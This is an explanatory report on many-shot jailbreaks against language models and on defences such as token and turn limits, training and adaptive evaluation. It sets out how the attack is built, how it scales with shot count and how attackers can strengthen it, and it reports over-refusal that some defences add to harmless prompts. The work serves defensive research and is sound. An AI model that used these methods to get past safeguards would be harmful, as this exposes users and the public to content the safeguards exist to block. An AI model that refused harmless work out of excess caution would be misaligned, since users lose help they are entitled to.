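# Defending language models against many-shot attacks: length limits, whole-conversation screening and training

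## How many-shot attacks work and why length matters

A many-shot attack is a type of jailbreak, a prompt designed to get a large language model past its safety training so that it answers a request it would normally refuse. The attacker fills the prompt with tens or hundreds of invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, then ends with the question they want answered. A model that refuses this last question when it is asked alone will often answer it after enough of these examples. The attack became practical when developers increased the amount of text that a model can read at once.

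### Tokens, roles and examples

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model's context window is the amount of text it can take into account at once, measured in tokens. At the start of 2023, a typical window held about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay, according to Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a short public account of the attack. By April 2024, some windows held a million tokens or more, the length of several long novels. Meta's April 2026 model, Muse Spark, has a window of one million tokens, according to Vals AI's *Muse Spark* (2026).

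When a user sends a message to a chat assistant, the software passes the conversation so far to the model as one long document. Role tags mark which passages come from the system (the developer's standing instructions), the user and the assistant. A user message and the assistant's reply together make one turn. Only the tags distinguish the assistant's past replies from the rest of the document, so if an attacker can write text under the assistant's tag, an invented reply is the same kind of input as a genuine one.

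Finally, many-shot attacks rely on in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. If a prompt contains a dozen film reviews, each labeled "positive" or "negative", and then a thirteenth without a label, the model will usually supply the missing label. Its weights, the numbers set during training, don't change. Each example is called a shot, and performance tends to improve as the number of shots increases.

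### The attack in outline

A many-shot attack uses in-context learning to work against a model's safety training by giving the model many examples of harmful questions being answered. Anil, Durmus and colleagues named the method and first tested it systematically in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (NeurIPS 2024). They used a "helpful-only" model, one tuned to follow instructions but never trained to avoid harm, to write hundreds of questions with compliant answers. They shuffled the pairs, formatted them as a dialogue between a user and the model under attack, added the target question and sent everything as a single query. In its basic form, the attack required access to an API, the programming interface through which developers send text to a model, because consumer products such as ChatGPT did not let users insert an invented conversation history.

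Gradual escalation is a different attack from many-shot prompting, although both are often called "multi-turn" or "context-based" jailbreaks. The attacker holds a real conversation with the model, starting with something harmless and moving step by step towards the harmful request. Crescendo is the best-known version. The assistant's earlier replies are genuine, may be few, and need not be harmful when read alone. A many-shot prompt is long and repetitive, and its harmful content is usually easy to see from the first example. A filter that catches repeated harmful answers could therefore miss an escalating conversation. Many defences have been tested only against Crescendo, and good results there do not establish that a defence can cope with 256 invented exchanges.

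A many-shot attack still relies mainly on its accumulated examples when they are spread over several turns. In *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026) gave the same harmful examples to Qwen3-VL-8B, a small model that reads text and images, first in one prompt and then across dialogue turns. With eight text examples, the attack succeeded 53% of the time in one prompt and 47% of the time across turns.

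### What the first experiments found

Most of Anil and colleagues' experiments used Claude 2.0, a 2023 model from Anthropic. The attack failed completely with 5 shots and worked consistently with 256 on requests for violent or hateful, deceptive, discriminatory and regulated content. They extended the prompts to nearly 70,000 tokens, and the rate of harmful answers did not level off. In another test, the examples showed an assistant giving yes-or-no answers typical of a malign personality, such as a psychopathic one. About 128 shots were enough for all five models tested (Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B) to adopt the pattern. Such answers are easier to elicit than a page of dangerous instructions, so this result doesn't establish 128 as a general threshold.

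A separate part of the team repeated the attack on HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, using its own code and somewhat different design choices. The many-shot attack succeeded more often against Claude 2.0 than the other jailbreaks in the benchmark did, sometimes by a wide margin.

These results are about models that nobody would now choose to deploy. They remain valuable because of the pattern that Anil and colleagues found in them.

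### The power law

Success rates don't show most of what happens at low shot counts. If a model refuses every time at both 5 and 20 shots, the success rate is zero in both cases, even if the harmful answer is far more probable at 20. Anil and colleagues therefore measured the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of given harmful answers, which is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the answer, with the sign reversed. An answer with a probability of 100% has an NLL of 0, one with 50% has about 0.7, and one with 1% has about 4.6. A lower NLL means a stronger attack. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so whole paragraphs have much higher NLLs, from around 100 to over 500 in the plots for insults and deceptive content.

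Averaged over many draws of examples and target questions, the NLL followed a simple curve:

NLL = C·n^(−α) + K

Here n is the number of shots. C sets the height of the curve at few shots, which the literature loosely calls the intercept; at exactly one shot n^(−α) equals 1, so the NLL is C + K. The exponent α, or slope, fixes how fast the NLL falls as the attacker adds examples. K is the floor that the curve approaches with unlimited examples. If K is zero, taking logarithms of both sides gives

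log NLL = log C − α·log n

and the curve becomes a straight line on a plot with logarithmic axes. That line is what Anil and colleagues saw across models once the shots were numerous enough.

Solving the first equation for n shows what an attacker has to pay. To bring the NLL down to some level L takes

n = (C / (L − K))^(1/α)

examples. Take K = 0 and α = 0.5, a value picked only for easy arithmetic. Halving the NLL then requires four times as many shots, and so does making up for a doubling of C. With α = 0.25 the factor is sixteen. A higher C can thus make an attack very long, but as long as α is above zero and L lies above K, some finite number of examples will do. This is why a defence that moves C and one that moves α deserve different verdicts, and Anil and colleagues' own training experiments mostly moved C.

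This is also why the size of the context window matters so much. If the 70,000-token prompts were the 256-shot ones, each example took about 270 tokens, and a million-token window could hold about 3,600 examples. With α = 0.5 and K = 0, that fourteenfold increase would cut the NLL to roughly a quarter. This is an extrapolation, since the fitted curves only covered up to hundreds of shots. But it is a natural concern, because each extension of the window lets attackers include more examples while the model's safety training stays the same.

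### Why the examples have this effect

Anil and colleagues also gave models growing numbers of harmless examples, from ordinary tests of logic, trivia and common sense, and the NLL of the right answers again fell along power laws. They take this as some evidence that the attack and ordinary in-context learning share a mechanism. If so, a defender cannot disable that mechanism without harming users, who rely on it whenever they show a model how they want something done.

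Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models tended to have larger exponents, so attacks on them needed fewer shots to reach a given probability of success. Anthropic's explanation is that larger models are better in-context learners, at least on some tasks, and a many-shot attack is a form of in-context learning.

Two later papers try to describe what happens inside the model. In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded the internal state of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B at the end of a fixed harmful question, preceded by increasing numbers of harmful examples. They projected these states onto a two-dimensional map fitted beforehand to harmful and harmless prompts. With one example, the question fell among the harmful prompts, where the model refuses. It moved progressively toward the harmless side with 2, 4 and 8 examples,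 and was on that side with 16. They interpret this drift as a temporary equivalent of fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples), as if the model had been trained on the harmful pairs for the duration of one prompt. Their interpretation relies on a first-order approximation, which assumes that the effective updates are small, and a correlation between drift and compliance does not prove that one causes the other. Still, the progressive movement fits an attack whose effect builds up across examples better than one triggered by a particular phrase.

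Zhang and colleagues treat the model instead as a mixture of two modes, one safe and one harmful. Safety training makes the prior probability λ of the harmful mode small without making it zero. Each harmful example then counts as a piece of evidence for that mode, of average weight w, and after k examples

P(harmful mode) = σ( log(λ/(1−λ)) + k·w )

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The result is an S-shaped curve, nearly flat while the prior dominates, then steep, then flat again near the top.

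The S-curve is an alternative to the power law that is more favorable to the attacker. Under the S-curve, making λ ten times smaller adds a roughly fixed number of examples (about 2.3/w) to what the attack needs, whereas under the power law, raising C multiplies the number needed. Zhang and colleagues tested only 0 to 12 examples, too short a range to tell the two curves apart. Their direct evidence for two modes is that two clusters described the internal states of Qwen3-VL-8B better than one, three or four did. This is suggestive, but answers that comply and answers that refuse would probably form two clusters under almost any theory.

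### Does the content of the examples matter, or only the length?

Many-shot attacks can work even when the attacker has no examples of the dangerous information they want. Anil and colleagues tested this by requesting deceptive content after giving the model examples from other categories. Examples about discrimination alone failed, but examples from every category except deception worked as well as the standard attack. The same pattern held for most of the categories they tested, so varied examples seem to make the attack work on topics the examples don't cover.

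Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, found instead that success depended much more on length in tokens than on the number of examples. They filled context windows of up to 128,000 tokens on Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models, using 128, 512 or 2,048 examples for the same total length. Varying the topics gave no consistent advantage. Harmless question-and-answer pairs worked about as well as harmful ones, and better on the Llama models. Even meaningless dummy text worked. As length increased, success peaked early, at about 500 to 1,000 tokens, declined, and rose again near the limit of the window.

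If this held generally, defences that look for harmful examples could miss attacks, since an attack need not contain any. But unlike Anil and colleagues, Kim and colleagues placed a malicious role-play instruction before the examples in their main experiments. With a harmless instruction, the models largely resisted, although attacks succeeded more often near the maximum length. The experiments therefore mostly show how a long context weakens a model's resistance to some other jailbreak, rather than how a model imitates a pattern of compliance. Kim and colleagues also took their examples from public datasets. They suggest that this may explain why topic variety did not help, because developers may already have trained the models on similar material.

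Zhang and colleagues' short prompts used only eight examples, so length is unlikely to explain their results. On GPT-5.4, a 2026 model, prompts with eight text examples succeeded 36% of the time when all the examples were harmful and 12% when only a quarter were. Drawing the examples from eight categories of harm instead of one raised success from 26% to 42%. The content and variety of the examples therefore matter in short prompts. Near the end of a very long context window, length itself may also cause problems, so defenders have reason to test with harmless filler as well as harmful examples.

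Attackers can also use fewer examples by combining the attack with other techniques. Anil and colleagues added a known jailbreak that sets two of the model's objectives against each other, for instance by demanding that the reply open with an agreeable phrase. On requests about regulated content, the combination raised the probability of a harmful answer at every length they tried, so the attacker needed fewer shots. Adding a computer-optimised string of characters to each example gave a large gain with no examples but a much smaller one in longer prompts. Changing the role tags, by swapping them, translating them or writing "Question" and "Answer" instead, shifted the intercept in the attacker's favour and left the slope about the same. A shot count measured on the plain attack is therefore an upper estimate of what a competent attacker needs.

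### How susceptible models are now

The most useful recent figures are the baselines that Chen and colleagues measured in 2026 before applying their own defence. They used the requests in HarmBench and in AdvBench, a similar collection, and judged the answers with a safety classifier, LlamaGuard-3. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded on undefended models.

| Model | Many-shot, HarmBench | Many-shot, AdvBench | Crescendo, HarmBench | Crescendo, AdvBench |
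|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10.2 | 10.1 | 46.0 | 100.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5 | 10.2 | 57.0 | 88.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.5 | 43.5 | 48.8 | 46.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.5 | 74.8 | 77.0 | 86.2 |

Chen and colleagues present these as 32-shot results, but elsewhere in the paper they give Llama's 63.5% as its peak at 64 shots and Qwen's 39.5% as the highest point of a rise over the range from 32 to 256 shots. The shot count is therefore doubtful, at least for the two small models. In a separate run with 256 shots, Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 10.7% and DeepSeek-V3 12.1%.

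A success rate of about one in ten is far below the consistent success against Claude 2.0, although the test sets and judges differ too much for a direct comparison. The lower rate may also reflect filters that a commercial API runs around the model, rather than an improvement in the model itself. Kim and colleagues left most commercial models out of their study because they may have such filters. The small open models, which anyone can run without filters, remain easy targets.

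Results also differ widely between the columns, so a good score against one kind of attack is poor evidence of how a model will handle another. GPT-4o resisted nine in ten many-shot attempts but, on AdvBench, no Crescendo attacks. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a report from Cisco's security group, found a similar pattern in closed frontier models, which ranked in a different order on single-prompt tests than on multi-turn tests.

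No success rate at dozens or hundreds of shots seems to be public for models released in 2026. The closest results come from Zhang and colleagues, who found that going from zero to twelve text examples raised the success rate from 11% to 47% against GPT-5.4 and from 19% to 51% against Gemini 3.5. These rates cannot be compared with Chen and colleagues' 10%, because twelve examples are too few for a many-shot attack and the experiments also used perturbed inputs, whose strength affected success. The results do show that harmful examples still make attacks on recent models more likely to succeed.

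Developers' own documents do not fill the gap in evidence on many-shot attacks. The jailbreak section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results for a fixed set of adversarial prompts and for attackers who adapt over several turns, but gives no separate figure for many-shot attacks. Both tests were run on the model without its production safeguards. OpenAI does describe Astra as much more robust than its predecessor, including over longer interactions. Anthropic's July 2026 summary of its tests of Claude Opus 5 refers to single-turn and multi-turn requests. Outside testers have also concentrated on other methods. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), which covers 7,826 harmful aims, the strongest attack was an automated search that repeatedly revises its prompt. It succeeded on between 5.0% and 8.8% of the aims, depending on the model.

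## Measuring a defence and what it must leave working

Developers publish so little about many-shot attacks on their current models that anyone choosing a defence will probably have to test it themselves. A service could stop these attacks by accepting only one short message at a time, which leaves no room for 256 invented exchanges, but then nobody could use it to write a novel or debug a large program. It therefore makes sense to begin with the legitimate prompts that a defence has to let through, and to measure its resistance to attacks afterwards.

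### Legitimate prompts that resemble the attack

Many-shot attacks most closely resemble many-shot prompting, in which a user teaches a model a task by giving it hundreds of worked examples. Agarwal, Singh and colleagues (2024) were the first to study this technique systematically, in *Many-Shot In-Context Learning*. According to *AdapShot* (2026), they obtained substantial improvements from hundreds of examples. *Inference Scaling for Long-Context Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024) links these improvements to the way many examples can counteract biases from pretraining, the first and largest stage of a model's training. This is a problem for defenders because attackers also want examples to override what the model learned in training.

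Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, measured how much extra examples help. They tested a version of Llama 2 with an 80,000-token window on five classification datasets, one of which contains bank customers' questions in 77 categories. Raising the number of labelled examples in the prompt from 10 to 1,000 increased accuracy by 36.8 percentage points on average and by up to 50.8. The banking examples average 27 tokens, so 1,000 of them take up about 27,000 tokens, the same as a 100-shot attack with examples of 270 tokens. A cap on tokens would block both prompts or neither, and a cap on the number of examples would block the banking prompt before the attack.

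Users could recover some of the loss by choosing their examples better. Bertsch and colleagues used a keyword search to pick the banking examples most similar to each new question. Accuracy was 51.5 points higher than with random examples when the prompt held one example, but only 4.9 points higher when it held 1,500. A few well-chosen examples can therefore provide much of the benefit of many random ones. However, this method requires a search system and a new prompt for every question, whereas a single long prompt could serve them all.

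Giving a model many examples helps with only some tasks. *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation* (Zou, Khalifa and Wang, 2024) found that classification and summarisation improved with more examples, while translation and reasoning showed no clear trend. On mathematics and science questions, *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet* (2025) reports worse results with 250 to 400 examples than with a few, partly because the model made more formatting errors. In *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026), accuracy first rose as the prompt got longer, but eventually fell below that of a prompt with no examples.

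Stronger models may also need the technique less. Bertsch and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B between 50 and 3,000 examples of a task with 151 categories, and accuracy levelled off early. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026), which concerns short prompts, reports smaller gains for proprietary models than for open ones. The people with most to lose are therefore those who adapt a model, particularly a small one, to a specialised task such as a company's own labelling scheme. They are likely to use all the length they can get. *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models* (2024), which reports experiments on 18 datasets, concludes that the main difficulty is now collecting enough examples to fill the window.

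A second legitimate use looks even more like an attack because the examples themselves are harmful. Someone who wants a model to flag hateful comments may show it hateful comments with the correct labels. In their study of the attack, Anil and colleagues similarly prompted Claude 2.0 with about 12 hand-labelled examples to judge whether answers were harmful, and it was right about 98% of the time on 2,000 test cases. *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (2025) applies in-context learning to personalised detection of harmful content.

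It is less clear that this work needs long prompts. In *SLM-Mod* (2024), a study of moderation on Reddit, adding two or four labelled comments improved GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini by less than 4% or made them worse, although Command R+ usually gained more. Models can also refuse this work before anyone adds a defence. In *LLM-based Semantic Augmentation for Harmful Content Detection* (2025), they often refused a simple request to clean up and explain hateful text. A fair test therefore records how often the undefended model refuses such work and attributes only the increase to the defence.

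Long fiction and long coding sessions resemble the attack in a different way. When a user writes a crime novel with an assistant over 200 exchanges, the assistant repeatedly describes violence at the user's request. A security engineer's session may contain many pages of working exploit code. The assistant's replies are usually genuine in both cases, but a writer who switches services may paste in the old conversation, and the new model then receives assistant replies that it never wrote.

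### Measuring harmful answers at each length

After listing the legitimate uses, the tester can measure the attack at a range of lengths, with and without the defence. Anil and colleagues repeatedly doubled the number of shots from 1 to 128, then tested 205. They made each longer prompt by adding examples in front of a shorter one and kept the same final question, so any change in the results came from the extra examples. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) used the same design to test defences on Llama 3.1 8B, with 100 target questions and 0 to 48 shots.

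The obvious measure is the share of sampled answers that are harmful. For requests about illegal or regulated goods, Anil and colleagues found no harmful answers from Claude 2.0 at 1, 2, 4 or 8 shots, but the share rose to 0.4% at 16 shots, 11.7% at 32 and 57.4% at 205. On these figures alone, the first eight examples appear to have no effect.

A sample of this kind is too small to show the effect of the early examples. Suppose eight shots raise the chance of a harmful answer from 0.01% to 0.1%. A tester who samples 500 answers at each length has a 95% chance of seeing no harmful ones before the increase and a 61% chance of seeing none after it. The most likely result is no harmful answers at either length, even though the attack has become ten times as effective. The NLL would fall from 9.2 to 6.9, because it depends on the probability itself, not on whether a harmful answer appears in the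 sample.

Measuring NLL also takes little compute. A language model computes a probability for each token of a prompt in turn, so one pass through a prompt with 200 examples gives the NLL of all 200 answers, each after a different number of earlier examples.

Evaluators still need to sample the model's answers. NLL is measured on one particular harmful answer, so a defence could raise it by changing the model's wording while the model still complies. A filter that blocks prompts or answers outside the model doesn't change the model's NLL at all. Outsiders may have to sample anyway, because many commercial services don't reveal token probabilities, which is why Anil and colleagues left Google's models out of their study.

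Sampling answers also introduces error from the judge that labels them. If a judge wrongly labels 2% of refusals as harmful, a measured attack success rate of 2% may consist entirely of mistakes. Judges also disagree with each other. Ackerman and Panickssery had Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo rate the same answers to an attack designed to make the model insult its user. When the only defence was stripping the standard role tags from the input, which forced the attacker to invent new ones, Sonnet rated 27% of the answers appropriate and GPT-4 Turbo rated 46% appropriate. When success rates are low, it is worth having a person read every answer the judge flags.

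### How many shots the attacker needs

The NLL measurements allow the tester to fit the power law and estimate how long an attack has to be. If the attack succeeds once the NLL falls to some level L, and the floor K is zero, the formula for the number of shots becomes

n = (C/L)^(1/α)

With C = 10, L = 1 and α = 0.5, this is 10², or 100. The table shows what happens when a defence changes one parameter at a time, assuming 270 tokens per example.

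| Defence | C | α | K | Shots needed | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.5 | 0 | 100 | 27,000 |
| Doubles C | 20 | 0.5 | 0 | 400 | 108,000 |
| Halves α | 10 | 0.25 | 0 | 10,000 | 2.7 million |
| Raises K to 0.5 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 400 | 108,000 |
| Raises K to 0.9 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 10,000 | 2.7 million |
| Raises K to 1.5 | 10 | 0.5 | 1.5 | No number is enough | – |

Doubling C leaves the attack well within a million-token window, but halving α makes it too long to fit. The last three rows use L − K in place of L, so the number of shots needed grows without limit as K approaches L. Once K is above L, the curve flattens out before it reaches the level the attacker needs, and no number of examples is enough. Anil and colleagues therefore want defences to flatten the slope or raise K.

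But a flatter slope also means that the attacker gains more from any reduction in C. If another jailbreak halves C from 10 to 5, the 10,000 shots in the third row fall to 625, or about 170,000 tokens. A defence that looks safe against the plain attack could therefore fail against a combined attack, even if the second jailbreak doesn't change the slope.

The result also depends heavily on L. An NLL of 1 corresponds to a probability of 37%, but an attacker who can try a hundred times may need only 1%. That is an NLL of 4.6, which the undefended curve reaches with only five shots. If a defence keeps the NLL from falling below 1.5, the attack counts as a failure at L = 1, but the model still gives the harmful answer about 22% of the time. L should therefore reflect how many attempts the service allows before it suspends an account.

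For real answers, which run to many tokens, the tester has to find L by experiment. Ackerman and Panickssery compared NLLs with the judges' verdicts on one set of harmful questions and estimated that harmful answers began to appear at an average NLL of about 1.0 per token. They then extrapolated the fitted line for a model they had trained to resist the attack. The line reached 1.0 at roughly 256 shots, or 32,000 tokens, about four times the 8,192-token window they worked with.

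This estimate is useful, but it extrapolates to more than five times the length of the longest attack tested, and a fitted curve cannot prove what happens at that length. For example, the undefended curve in the table, 10·n^(−0.5), differs by less than 5% between 4 and 48 shots from a curve with a floor, 10.8·n^(−0.63) + 0.5. Ordinary noise could hide that difference. But the first curve falls to 0.4 at 625 shots, while the second never falls below 0.5. A test that stopped at 48 shots could not distinguish a defence with a floor from one without.

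The power law may also be the wrong curve. If Zhang and colleagues are right that attack success follows an S-shaped curve, the success rate can stay near zero throughout the tested range and then climb steeply beyond it. Kim and colleagues' attacks became more successful again near the limit of the context window. However, Anil and colleagues saw no change in slope on larger models up to hundreds of shots. It is safest to test up to the longest prompt the deployed system will accept, and to claim nothing about longer ones.

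### What the tests of harmless use cover

Researchers usually check for side effects with public benchmarks. Each covers a small part of what people do with a model.

| Test | What the model has to do | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| OR-Bench | Answer harmless requests that look harmful, and refuse harmful ones | Requests that follow a long conversation |
| XSTest, OKTest | Answer short, harmless questions with alarming wording | Requests that follow a long conversation |
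| Parity task | Work out a simple rule from up to 64 examples | Learning from long or harmful examples |
| MT-Bench | Answer an open-ended question and one follow-up | Anything after the second turn |
| LongBench v2 | Answer multiple-choice questions about long documents and other long inputs | Writing or coding with a user over many turns |

The first three benchmarks measure over-refusal, which a developer would miss by looking only at attack success. Chen and colleagues used XSTest and OKTest to compare their own defence with MUSE, an existing method that trains a model on multi-turn attacks. MUSE raised the share of harmless prompts that Llama 3.1 8B refused from 9% to 28% on XSTest and from 8% to 17% on OKTest.

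The parity task tests whether a model can still learn from examples. Ackerman and Panickssery showed the model strings of 16 ones and zeros, each followed by the matching string of "evens" and "odds", and gave no instructions. The model had to infer the task from the examples, so a defence that damaged in-context learning in general would lower the score. But a defence might leave this ability intact and still stop the model from learning to label hateful comments, which the parity task would not reveal because strings of digits don't resemble an attack.

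LongBench v2 is the only one of these tests with really long inputs, but it can only reveal a loss of ability if the undefended model scores well above chance. Its questions have four options, so guessing gives a score of about 25%. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, undefended Llama 3.1 8B scored 27.0, and two training-based defences lowered this to 24.5 and 25.4. We can learn almost nothing about the defences from these small drops, since the undefended model was hardly better than chance. A loss would be much easier to detect in GPT-4o, which scored 54.2, or Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 63.3.

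The short-prompt tests cannot show harm to long conversations, and Ackerman and Panickssery's results include harm that these tests missed. Their trained model refused fewer harmless OR-Bench requests than the original, matched it on the parity task and showed no significant difference on MT-Bench. They then gave both models long, harmless conversations to continue, including real ones from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots. When the two judges compared the models' replies side by side, they preferred the original model's in 52% to 59% of cases and the trained model's in 18% to 23%.

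The trained model had not begun to refuse, and the judges rated its replies as appropriate when they saw each one on its own. Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the preference to style, since the trained model explained less and used fewer lists. This drawback is mild, but it shows that a defence can change how a model behaves late in a conversation without affecting the usual scores. The MT-Bench result was also less reassuring than "no significant difference" suggests, because its confidence interval allowed for a loss of up to 0.57 points on a score of about 8.

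A better test would use long conversations of the kinds listed at the start, such as labelling jobs, novels and coding sessions, that are as long as the attacks. It would count refusals and compare replies in pairs, since rating replies one at a time did not reveal the difference here. Ackerman and Panickssery showed the judges each pair in both orders, which guards against a judge that favours whichever reply comes first.

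### Attackers who know the defence

So far the attack has stayed the same while the defence changed, but real attackers can adapt, and published defences do much worse when researchers allow for this. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates close to zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

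They did this with known techniques, tuned to each defence. An automated attacker proposes prompts, scores the results, keeps the most promising prompts and uses them to write the next batch. Nasr and colleagues ran versions of this loop based on reinforcement learning, evolutionary search and gradients (calculations of how small changes to the input affect the output). They also held an online competition in which more than 500 people tried to break the defences by hand. On a selected subset of the tests, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants as a group succeeded every time.

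The defences that failed included the main types that developers might use against many-shot attacks. A fixed set of attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against two defences that add text to the prompt, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to resist jailbreaks, failed on every HarmBench request. Of four filters that screen text for attacks, three let through more than 90% of the adaptive attacks and the best let through 71%.

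None of these 12 defences was built for many-shot attacks, and several address prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model processes for someone else. The percentages therefore do not predict how well a many-shot defence would work. They also come from tests with a very strong attacker, who had ample computing power and, in the tests of filters, access to the filter's confidence score. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are still useful against unsophisticated attackers. But their results mean that a low attack success rate on a fixed set of prompts is very weak evidence about what an informed attacker could do.

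*Revisiting JBShield* (2026) also treats adaptive evaluation as a precondition for credible safety claims. It cites an independent attack on Circuit Breakers by Schwinn and Geisler, who needed only three modifications to an attack from the original evaluation to reach 100% success on both released models. It also cites work by Bailey and colleagues on defences that monitor a model's internal states. They searched for inputs that produced both a harmful answer and harmless-looking internal states, so a defence that reads internal states can still be attacked.

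By this standard, the evidence for many-shot defences is thin. In their main experiments, Chen and colleagues tested their defence against four existing attacks, none designed to defeat it. The attacks' success rates of under 5% are best read as a lower bound on what an informed attacker could achieve. In an adaptive test, the attacker would know how the defence works and could change the format, content and order of the examples, or combine them with another jailbreak. The figure to report is the smallest number of shots with which any of these attacks reached L.

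Testing against a fixed set of attacks is still a sensible first step, because a defence that fails against them needs no further testing. If a defence passes, Nasr and colleagues advise its inventors to spend time trying to break it by hand, since they are often best placed to know its weaknesses, and then to release it in a form that other people can easily attack.

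## Limiting turns and tokens

The easiest defence to test this way is a limit on how much conversation the model receives. A service can impose one without retraining the model or judging what anyone writes. It can end a chat after a set number of turns, reject any input above a set number of tokens, or delete the oldest messages as new ones arrive. It can also have a model replace the older messages with a summary, which developers call compaction.

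Anil and colleagues described shortening the context window as the simplest way to prevent many-shot attacks entirely, but they preferred a solution that would let users keep the benefits of long inputs. How much users lose depends on whether the limit applies to turns or tokens. The best-known limit, on Microsoft's Bing Chat, applied to turns.

### Bing Chat's turn limits

Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine in February 2023, at first with no limit on chat length. A week later, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a blog post on the early results, reported that in sessions of 15 or more questions, the chatbot could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into unhelpful answers in a tone that Microsoft had not intended. Microsoft suggested that this happened because very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and because the model sometimes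 copied the user's tone. Many-shot attacks exploit similar imitation, although Microsoft was concerned about strange and unpleasant replies rather than dangerous instructions.

On 17 February 2023, Microsoft limited Bing Chat users to 5 turns per session and 50 per day (OnMSFT, *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session*, published the same day). After the fifth turn, users had to clear the conversation and start a new topic. Microsoft said in its announcement that the vast majority of users found their answers within 5 turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

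These figures leave out the people the limit affected most. If Microsoft counted messages from both sides, 50 messages are 25 turns, five times the limit. The announcement included no figure for conversations of 6 to 24 turns, which the limit also cut short. Microsoft soon acknowledged that many users wanted longer chats back.

Microsoft relaxed the limits in steps. Within a week, users had 6 turns per session and 60 per day (Search Engine Land, *Bing limits chat sessions*). The daily limit rose to 100 on 24 February, and the limits became 10 and 120 on 8 March (Digital Trends, *Microsoft tests the daily turn limit of Bing Chat once again*, 2023). They rose to 15 and 150 on 13 March (OnMSFT) and to 20 and 200 on 25 March (Pureinfotech, *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits*, 2023). By 1 June they had reached 30 and 300 (Okemwa, *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30*, 2023).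 Thirty turns are 60 messages, so the June limit would have affected fewer than 1% of the conversations that Microsoft described in February.

Microsoft had also addressed part of the problem more directly, with a new tagging system that helped the model distinguish the user's messages, search results and its own replies. gHacks described the system in *Microsoft pumps Bing Chat sessions to 8 turns*, which covers an intermediate increase in the turn limit, and took the increase as a sign that the tags were working.

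### Why a turn limit misses the attack

Even the first Bing turn limit would not have blocked a standard many-shot attack, because the attacker puts all 256 invented exchanges into one query, which counts as one turn. An API provider could instead count the entries tagged as assistant replies, but the attacker can write the whole dialogue inside a single user message. Controlling who may supply assistant replies is a separate defence.

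Turn limits are more relevant to gradual escalation, in which the attacker needs the model's genuine replies. *Automating Deception* (2025) tested seven models with and without the earlier conversation, and attacks on the GPT models succeeded significantly more often with it. In *SafeDialBench* (2025), a benchmark of multi-turn attacks, safety scores stayed stable for three or four turns and then fell sharply. A limit would therefore have to be about four turns to prevent this drop. That is stricter than the limit Bing users complained about, and few people could debug a program in four turns.

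Attackers may also be able to compress a conversation to fit within the limits. *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* (2026) describes one existing method, M2S, which rewrites a multi-turn attack as a single prompt. When a session ends, the attacker can also open another and paste in whatever the last one produced.

A daily limit helps in a different way, by restricting the number of attempts. If an attack works once in a hundred tries, someone with 50 tries has a 39% chance of at least one success. With 300 tries, the chance is 95%. The benefit disappears if the attacker can open several accounts, but the limit helps against every kind of jailbreak and does not inconvenience most users.

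### What a token limit lets through

A token limit applies to the whole input, however the attacker divides it into messages. The prompts that Anil and colleagues used are estimated at about 270 tokens per example, so an 8,000-token limit would allow about 30 examples.

But the attacker chooses how long the examples are. Kim and colleagues used sets that averaged from about 62.5 to 1,000 tokens per example. The table shows how many examples of each size fit under various limits.

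| Limit in tokens | Long examples (1,000 tokens) | Medium examples (270 tokens) | Short examples (62.5 tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 4 | 15 | 64 |
| 8,000 | 8 | 30 | 128 |
| 32,000 | 32 | 120 | 512 |
| 160,000 | 160 | 590 | 2,560 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 3,700 | 16,000 |

Claude 2.0's answers about regulated goods at 16 and 32 shots suggest that a 4,000-token limit would have stopped nearly all attacks that used medium-length examples, while an 8,000-token limit would have let through about one in ten. Newer models may be harder to attack, but the comparison gives an idea of how low a limit has to be if it is the only defence.

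The limit is more useful when something else has already weakened the attack. On the undefended curve from the worked example (C = 10, α = 0.5, K = 0), the NLL at 30 shots is 1.8, which means a 16% chance of the harmful answer. If training doubles C, the chance at the same limit falls to under 3%. Anil and colleagues accept that raising C might be enough for deployed models with a bounded context, but they object that attackers can add other jailbreaks, which lower C again. In this example, an attacker who halves the original C raises the chance at 30 shots to 40%.

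Shortening the examples may help the attacker less than the table suggests. In Anil and colleagues' prompts, every extra example also made the prompt longer, so their results can't be used to tell whether the number of examples or the number of tokens made the attacks more successful. When Kim and colleagues separated the two, length mattered most, and the number of examples changed only the point at which success began to decline after its early peak.

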